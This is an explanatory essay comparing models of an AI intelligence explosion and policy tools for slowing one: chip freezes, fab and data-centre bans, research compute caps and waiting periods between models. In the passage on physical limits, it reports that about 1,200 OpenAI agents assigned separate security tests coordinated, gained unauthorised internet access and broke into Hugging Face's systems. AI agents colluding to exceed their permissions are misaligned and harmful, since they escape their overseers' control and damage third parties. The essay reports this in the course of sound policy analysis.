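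Freezing compute would not by itself reduce the number of frontier-scale experiments, because training runs would stop growing too. A developer could run more of them by training smaller models for release. But a far larger research workforce would still not have many more experiments to learn from than today's workforce does.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The models above assume that enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

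Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks, so doing them better counts as efficiency. Tadepalli keeps the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed and treats the tasks as complements, so neglecting one holds up the rest.

Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. In Tadepalli's main calibration, if AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency would raise research output to only about six times what the humans could produce alone. If AI could do 90%, the limit would be about 370 times.

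Gains in capability alone fail to sustain a takeoff for a different reason. Each newly automated task needs chips, so a fixed stock must cover more and more tasks. Efficiency gains enlarge the automated workforce, much as population growth enlarges a human one.

An explosion in this model means that progress keeps accelerating with no new chips or human researchers. Two conditions must both hold:

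efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β.

When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. λ and β mean the same as before, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives its returns, which must exceed 1.

The returns to efficiency research equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli combines four estimates to conclude that the compute needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the returns are 1.07. Each doubling of all the research done so far therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to offset ideas becoming harder to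 find.

No one has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and task lengths. If real research has a similar mix of short and long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. The estimated returns to capability are 3.45.

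That figure relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks that took more than one hour would reduce the returns to about 1.4, which is still enough. METR's tasks are also tidy, which probably makes automation look easier than it is.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so either condition could fail. Both held in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this as a 49% probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust result. Its growth rate was also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the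 fastest fifth.

An explosion in this sense need not be fast. If returns were 1.07 and AI did nearly all the research, each doubling of efficiency would take at most about 4% less time than the one before. Progress would become ten times faster only after about 51 doublings, and it might reach physical limits before then. Chan and colleagues' figure is nine doublings, because their ratio is about 1.4. Neither figure includes the initial jump in pace when millions of automated researchers start work, which could matter more than the acceleration that follows.

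### What freezing the number of chips would do

Neither of Tadepalli's conditions includes the number of chips. *From AGI to ASI* points out that better software has the same effect as a larger fleet of chips. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, a fixed fleet gains as much capacity each year as a fleet growing at the recent rate with unchanged software. So in this model, if both conditions hold, a freeze on chips can slow an explosion but not prevent it.

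How much a chip freeze would slow a takeoff depends on how long the takeoff would otherwise last. Suppose AI does nearly all the research, the stock of chips would have grown 2.5-fold a year, and the freeze takes effect on the first day of the takeoff.

| Length of takeoff with chips growing | With chips frozen | With chips frozen, if the pace depends only on the square root of chips |
|---|---|---|
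| 6 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | 69 months | 39 months |

*(The middle column assumes that the pace is proportional to the number of chips.)*

A freeze slows the fastest takeoffs least, because few new chips would have arrived in time to matter. Switching off existing chips would have a more predictable effect. Under the same assumptions, switching off half of them would at most double the length of the takeoff.

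If the efficiency condition fails and the capability condition holds, a freeze does much more. Progress would slow down on a fixed stock of chips, but growth in chips can make up for the weak returns. Tadepalli's equations then imply that, in the long run,

growth rate of efficiency = growth rate of chips × returns / (1 − returns).

With returns of 0.5 and a stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year, efficiency also grows 2.5-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of the stock halves that of efficiency, as in the proportional model of ordinary progress. If the stock stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency falls towards zero.

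The pace of progress can take a long time to fall. With returns of 0.8, each doubling of efficiency on a fixed stock of chips would take up to 19% longer than the last. If the first doubling took nine months, a thousandfold gain would take about 18 years, compared with seven and a half years at a steady pace.

If the capability condition fails, more chips cannot keep progress going. Human researchers then limit progress, and only adding more of them could keep raising that limit fast enough.

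| Conditions that hold | Share of simulations | If chips keep growing | If chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | An explosion | A slower explosion |
| Capability only | 37% | Sustained progress | Progress fades |
| Efficiency only | 7% | Progress fades unless human researchers multiply | The same |
| Neither | 7% | Progress fades unless human researchers multiply | Progress fades, probably sooner |

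Tadepalli concludes that governments wanting to prevent an explosion should target efficiency. In the main calibration, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. That would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a developer can keep secret a way to run its models with less compute, and outsiders would not know how much progress to forbid.

### What the two conditions leave out

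The chips in Tadepalli's model only run automated researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model omits experimental compute, which could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion, and limits on training compute.

The paper's appendix gives figures that show how much experiments could matter. Compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, and spending on it has grown 3.7-fold a year. If experiments count as research input in that proportion, total input has grown faster than the number of staff, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8. If a freeze then stopped experimental compute from growing, only labour, which has a weight of one third, could keep growing. The returns to adding automated researchers would be about 0.27, far too low for an explosion.

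This calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and experiments, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If their higher estimate is right, automated researchers could work around a shortage of experiments, and the returns would stay close to Tadepalli's.

Training compute could also be a bottleneck, because some algorithms show their benefits only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality above the level of training compute adds nothing. If training compute stayed at 10, better algorithms could raise capability to at most 100, however good the automated researchers were.

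The real world is probably less extreme, but scale has mattered a great deal. In one of Tadepalli's four sources, researchers retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of that was independent of scale. At that rate, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1. Tadepalli gives this estimate little weight because an explosion depends on the cost of running AI rather than training it.

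A freeze could therefore do more than the two conditions suggest. The central estimate of 1.07 is so close to 1 that if a freeze slowed efficiency gains by a tenth, through fewer experiments or smaller training runs, it would turn an explosion into a gradual slowdown. But the true value could be higher or lower, and if efficiency returns are really 2, a freeze would have to cut efficiency gains by half to do the same.

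Some delays have little to do with the number of chips. A large training run can take three months or more, and automated researchers can't learn from the finished model until the run ends. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

### Loops that need new hardware

AI could also speed up its own progress by increasing the supply of compute. These feedback loops are slower because factories and data centres take time to build. Restrictions on chips and sites would affect these loops directly.

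AI already helps engineers design chips, and better chips give AI more computing power. Existing fabs can make the improved chips and owners can install them in existing data centres, so a ban on new fabs or data centres would leave most of this loop intact. A cap on the total computing power of new chips would break the loop, as would the limits on chip-design research in MIRI's draft treaty.

AI could also help produce more chips, first by reducing waste in existing fabs and later by controlling the robots that build and run new ones. This feedback loop would be slow even without restrictions, and a moratorium on fabs would stop most of it.

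Better AI already brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which make AI better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that this loop through money adds to the software loop, and that progress accelerates by itself if their combined strength exceeds 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.8 and the loop through money added 0.3, the total of 1.1 would produce a takeoff. A freeze on chips would prevent it by leaving only the software loop. Higher interest rates would mean that each dollar of expected revenue paid for fewer chips, which would also weaken the loop through money, but probably only a little.

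| Loop | Time for one round | Restriction that acts most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Better software on existing chips | Days to months | None, except through scarcer compute for experiments and training |
| Better chip designs | Design time plus at least four months | Cap on the computing power of new chips |
| More fabs | Two to four years | Moratorium on fabs |
| Revenue that pays for more compute | 12 to 18 months if it needs a new data centre | Bans on data centres, caps on chips, higher interest rates |

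In the longer run, AI could expand industry as a whole, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls an industrial explosion. Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so adding more machines without more workers eventually adds little output. If AI and capable robots replaced nearly all of those workers, robots could mine materials, build power stations and factories, and make more robots and chips.

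The growth rate depends on how quickly such an economy could copy itself. High-tech factories take about one to three years to build. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them were always doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Robots could multiply faster. A $100,000 robot working around the clock could do the work of five people paid $50,000 each, and would pay for itself in under six months. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as a sign that much faster growth faces no obvious physical barrier.

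Bans on fabs and data centres would stop this industrial growth from feeding back into AI, because extra steel and electricity don't make AI smarter without chips. They wouldn't stop robots from building other kinds of factory. They would also be hardest to maintain at this stage, because countries would know that a rival that allowed unlimited building could soon have most of the world's industry.

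### Would a software takeoff stay inside the computer?

A takeoff confined to existing chips might produce extremely capable AI that changes the world slowly. Chan and colleagues note that scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation could hold back new technology even if AI were far better than people at research. For example, a drug trial takes time even if its designer is highly capable. AI could also become superhuman at mathematics and programming, where it can check its own answers quickly, long before it became superhuman at everything else.

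MacAskill and Moorhouse think these physical limits would probably not prevent a century of technological progress in a decade, because some fields need few experiments, simulations can replace others, and abundant AI researchers could design the remaining experiments extremely well. After allowing for physical limits, they suppose that research effort would have to grow 10,000-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario it grows ten-million-fold, with 10,000-fold coming from better algorithms and a further thousandfold from more chips. A freeze on chips would therefore leave only just enough growth if algorithms kept improving at the same speed, and too little if having fewer chips slowed that improvement.

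Physical limits protect against harm less than they might seem to. A new virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine needs factories and someone to inject each dose. A cyberattack needs no factory. In 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately coordinated with one another. Using chips that were already running, they gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

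## When restrictions begin and end, and the rebound after them

Many restrictions eventually end, and AI progress could speed up when they do. While a restriction lasts, engineers still design better chips, researchers still find better algorithms, and investors may hold back money they would have spent. Overhang is the unused potential that builds up as a result. If developers could use all of it at once, AI would soon reach the level it would have reached without the restriction.

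AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for what could happen after a pause ends. Developers might catch up completely with where they would have been, or progress might resume at its old rate, so that a two-year pause left AI two years behind for good. The outcome would probably fall between the two. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and they use revenue from each model to fund the next. A developer that skipped several models would lack that experience and revenue, which makes a full catch-up less likely.

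### A short early pause and a long gradual limit

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, judges a slowdown by how much time it adds in a "critical window". This is a range of capabilities in which AI is close enough to dangerous that people can study the danger in real systems, but is not yet very dangerous. A month of safety research or lawmaking achieves more in this window than it would earlier.

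Suppose AI advances one level every six months and the critical window runs from level 4 to level 6.

| Restriction | Time spent in the window |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Six-month pause at level 2, then the old speed | 12 months |
| Six-month pause just before level 4, then double speed until AI has caught up | 6 months |
| Half speed from level 2 to level 6 | 24 months |

The pause at level 2 only delays the window. A pause just before the window, followed by a strong rebound, halves the time inside it. Calero therefore prefers a limit that begins before the window, lasts through it and rises gradually. Nobody knows exactly where the window starts, so regulators would need to be able to tighten or loosen the limit as evidence came in.

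The longer a limit lasts, the cheaper it becomes to reach the forbidden level, because chips and algorithms keep improving. More companies and countries could then break the limit, and they would gain more by doing so. Thieves would also have longer to steal dangerous models. However, years of weak demand might slow chipmaking, and then the overhang would grow less. Calero accepts that a complete pause could be better if the danger would arrive suddenly, without warning signs, or if preparing for it would take very long.

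### The argument over early delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours slowing down late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes that safety research goes fastest just after very capable AI first exists, because researchers can finally test the real system. Progress is fastest for weeks or months, stays fairly fast for about another year, and then slows. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it widely. Bostrom also warns that if an early pause seemed pointless, people would be less willing to pause again when it mattered.

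These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, many of whom would die while waiting for the medicine that superintelligence might invent. In the simplest version, a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so launching at once is better than never launching unless the chance that the launch kills everyone is above 97%. Someone who also cared about future generations could reasonably wait far longer.

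Grace argues that early delay is also valuable because safety researchers and policymakers keep working during it, relations between governments can improve, and the public may change its mind and demand more time. Public opinion can move fast, as it did on data centres in 2026. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) adds that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.

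The two views differ less than they seem to, because whether an early pause helps depends largely on how strong the rebound is. If a month in the critical window were worth four earlier months, a six-month early pause would be worth six weeks in the window, which is modest but useful. A rebound that shortened the window by six months would lose four times what the pause had gained.

### How strong rebounds have been

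AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then improved unusually fast until it was back on trend. It found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War took over industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Very few people build such cars, so in a more important field, engineers might have adopted jet engines sooner and more smoothly.

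AI Impacts suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the guidelines that replaced the halt a year later still prohibited some of these experiments. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled workers. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, as AI does for advanced chips, those inputs improve more slowly too.

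This is only moderate evidence against a rebound in AI. Few technologies have gone through a clean, temporary halt, so there were few chances for a rebound to appear. Bitcoin mining did recover within months of China's crackdown, and American borrowing recovered when the credit controls of 1980 ended. The miners still had their machines and the lenders still had their customers, which suggests that a rebound is strongest when a restriction removes permission but leaves everything else in place.

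A reader commenting on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* predicts a huge rebound in AI. If each generation of chips were four times as good as the last and three generations came out during a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power afterwards. If computing power per dollar instead grew by 30% a year, in line with long-run prices, the gain over three years would be 2.2-fold.

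Chip purchases growing 2.5-fold a year would have risen nearly 16-fold in that time. To return to the trend, companies would therefore have to spend about seven times as much per year as before the pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to fund such leaps, because the costs are enormous and the returns are unknown.

Some opponents of a pause fear that there would be no rebound at all. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", because the surge of investment behind AI's progress would be hard to restart. Grace thinks a very long halt is unlikely, since people would hardly forget about something so valuable. But markets can take years to recover. After the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq share index did not regain its March 2000 peak until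 2015.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a rebound is a side effect of a delay, and that people should not assume it outweighs the delay without looking closely. This is sensible for a long restriction, but less reassuring for a short one that ends just as AI is becoming dangerous.

### What each restriction leaves behind

Data-centre bans, fab moratoria and higher interest rates would leave the industry in very different states when they ended.

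Chip factories keep running during a data-centre ban. If companies install the chips abroad, world compute keeps growing. They could store the chips instead, but few would do so for long because chips lose value quickly. When the ban ends, any stored chips still need buildings, which take 12 to 18 months to build unless developers already have half-finished ones.

A halt to chip production leaves no stockpile. The idle factories could start delivering AI chips again after about four months, but any new factories that the moratorium had blocked would take two to four years to build. Designers would have kept working during the halt, so the first chips made after it would be better than any made before.

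Higher interest rates leave factories, sites and designs intact. Once rates fall and investors regain confidence, companies can place new orders within a few quarters.

Suppose the world's compute starts at 1 and doubles every year, and that each restriction stops this growth for exactly a year. This greatly exaggerates the effect of interest rates, because only a financial crash could stop growth for that long.

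| What happened to growth | When the freeze ends | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Data-centre ban, chips go abroad | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Data-centre ban, chips stored, buildings ready | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Data-centre ban, chips stored, buildings take 18 months | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Halt to chip production and new fabs | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Investment slump after a rate rise | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

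*(Chips don't wear out. After the production halt, factories make 0.5 a year, as they did in the year before it, because new ones are not yet open. After the slump, growth stays at zero for six months and then resumes at its old rate.)*

After two years, the stock of chips is two years behind under the fab moratorium and 18 months behind under the slump, so both delays are longer than the freeze that caused them. The fab figure is the most pessimistic, since AI companies could outbid phone makers for factory space. If that let growth resume at its old rate, compute would reach 2 and then 4.

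The fourth row has the most dangerous rebound. Compute stays flat for two and a half years and then grows eightfold within six months. This assumes that chipmakers keep expanding even though their customers have nowhere to put the chips, and that builders can open a huge amount of data-centre space at once. The real jump would be smaller, and a government could reduce it further by ending the ban in stages, for example by allowing a fixed number of new megawatts each quarter.

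Developers could keep using better algorithms on existing chips during all of these freezes. Limits on compute therefore leave less algorithmic progress unused than a ban on training new models would, except for algorithms that need very large training runs.

### Which restrictions could act during a fast takeoff

A restriction may come too late if a government waits until a takeoff has begun. Estimates of a takeoff's length are very uncertain, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a takeoff that lasts 18 months without a slowdown. The table shows what part of a shorter, a similar and a longer takeoff each restriction could affect if a government adopted it on the first day.

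| Restriction | Delay before it reduces compute | 6-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off existing data centres | Almost none | All | All | All |
| Ban on opening finished data centres | Weeks or months | Part | Most | Most |
| Halt to AI chip production | About 4 months | Last 2 months | Last 14 months | Last 32 months |
| Ban on starting construction | 12 to 18 months | None | Last 6 months at most | Last 18 to 24 months |
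| Higher interest rates | Peak effect after about 18 months | Very little | Little | Mostly the second half |
| Ban on new data-centre applications | 2 years or more | None | None | Last 12 months at most |
| Ban on new fabs | 2 to 4 years | None | None | Last 12 months at most |

The last four restrictions could affect a six-month takeoff only if governments had adopted them before it began. In an 18-month takeoff, the same is true of bans on new applications and new fabs, and nearly true of the other two.

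Even stopping all new chips on the first day of a six-month takeoff would lengthen it only to about eight months. Starting earlier helps mainly because fewer chips would exist when the takeoff begins. If the number of chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, nine months without new ones would leave half as many as there would otherwise be, which could at most double the takeoff's length. A worldwide ban on starting construction would have to begin 21 to 27 months before the takeoff to have this effect. Having fewer chips would probably also postpone the takeoff, although algorithms would keep improving in the meantime.

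If a limit is most useful when it takes effect just before AI becomes dangerous, a government must adopt a construction ban about two years earlier, before it can know when that will be. Calero suggests setting a weak limit early and tightening it as evidence arrives, possibly through automatic triggers. A trigger could be the share of a company's compute that goes to AI systems doing its own research, or a sudden rise in test scores. Calero also gives a counterargument, that a government with this power might use it when another tool would be better.

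### Caps and taxes on research compute

Calero opposes both data-centre bans and limits on chip factories because they affect too much besides dangerous research. A data-centre ban restricts customers' use of AI as much as AI research, and also affects specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Calero would instead cap the compute that each company uses for research and development each year, and tax that compute at a rate that rises steeply as the company approaches its cap. A separate cap on any single training run would prevent a company from using its whole allowance on one enormous model. Companies could earn a higher yearly cap by showing regulators that they can handle faster progress safely.

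A cap on research compute applies to existing chips, which the blunt restrictions mostly don't affect. Under a freeze on new chips, a company could still move its existing chips from serving customers to research. A research cap would prevent this but still let the company build data centres for its customers. If AI systems were already doing most of the research, the cap would also limit how many of them could work at once.

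Enforcing a research cap would require far more information. An inspector can see a building site from the road and count the chips leaving a factory, but to enforce the cap they would need to know what those chips are computing. Calero would rely on companies' own records and check them by subtracting the compute used for customers from the total. That check is weakest in a software intelligence explosion. An automated researcher is an AI model answering requests, so its work looks much like service to a customer, and a dishonest company could record it that way. A company could also split into smaller ones, each with its own cap.

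A cap would mainly restrain the leading companies, so others could catch up with them. A tax has a different weakness, because companies become willing to pay more as AI becomes more valuable. A company that expected to win a takeoff might pay almost any rate. Calero therefore recommends caps for sudden dangers and taxes for harms that grow gradually.

The overhang would also be larger than after any of the blunt restrictions. Chips would keep accumulating in working data centres, and a company could move them to research within days of the cap ending or of deciding to break it. Regulators would have to raise the cap slowly and monitor companies for as long as it lasted.

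### Waiting periods between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls for slower gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes instead that a company that has trained a model much more capable than earlier ones wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A regulator could lengthen the wait substantially.

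Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic lost control of its AI after six more generations of models, waiting 14 days each time would delay that point by 84 days, and Häggström thinks it may take far fewer generations. Over the same six generations, the longer waits would add 12 to 18 months.

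| Takeoff without restrictions | No new chips from the first day | 14-day waits | 60- to 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 9 months | 18 to 24 months |
| 12 months | 20 months | 15 months | 24 to 30 months |
| 24 months | 69 months | 27 months | 36 to 42 months |

*(The chip freeze assumes that progress is proportional to the number of chips. The waits assume six generations and no progress while waiting.)*

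A chip freeze has the most effect in a slow takeoff, while waiting periods add the same number of months at any takeoff speed. Waiting periods are therefore best suited to the very fast takeoffs in which a construction ban would come too late. They also directly interrupt the loop in which each model builds the next, without taking chips away from customers.

The figures for waiting are upper limits. A company could continue its research during each wait with its staff and older models. It could also improve a model in many steps, each too small to count as producing a much stronger model, so a regulator would need a way to add the steps together.

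A short delay can still be useful if people work hard during it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The number alone doesn't show how many were serious, but it suggests there was plenty of work to do.

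Enforcing a waiting period would require people inside the company who know when a model finished training, how capable it is and which model each research project is using. Satellite images and electricity bills don't show any of this. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators in AI companies with about the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do. A government that wanted to use waiting periods in a takeoff would need such evaluators at every leading company before the takeoff began, because passing a law during it might be too slow.

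A company could also pause without waiting for a law. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company halt its work on making AI more capable, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. The pause could begin immediately, and the company could restart quickly and easily because it would still have all its chips and researchers. Rivals would struggle to decide whether to trust the pause unless outsiders could check that the research had stopped.
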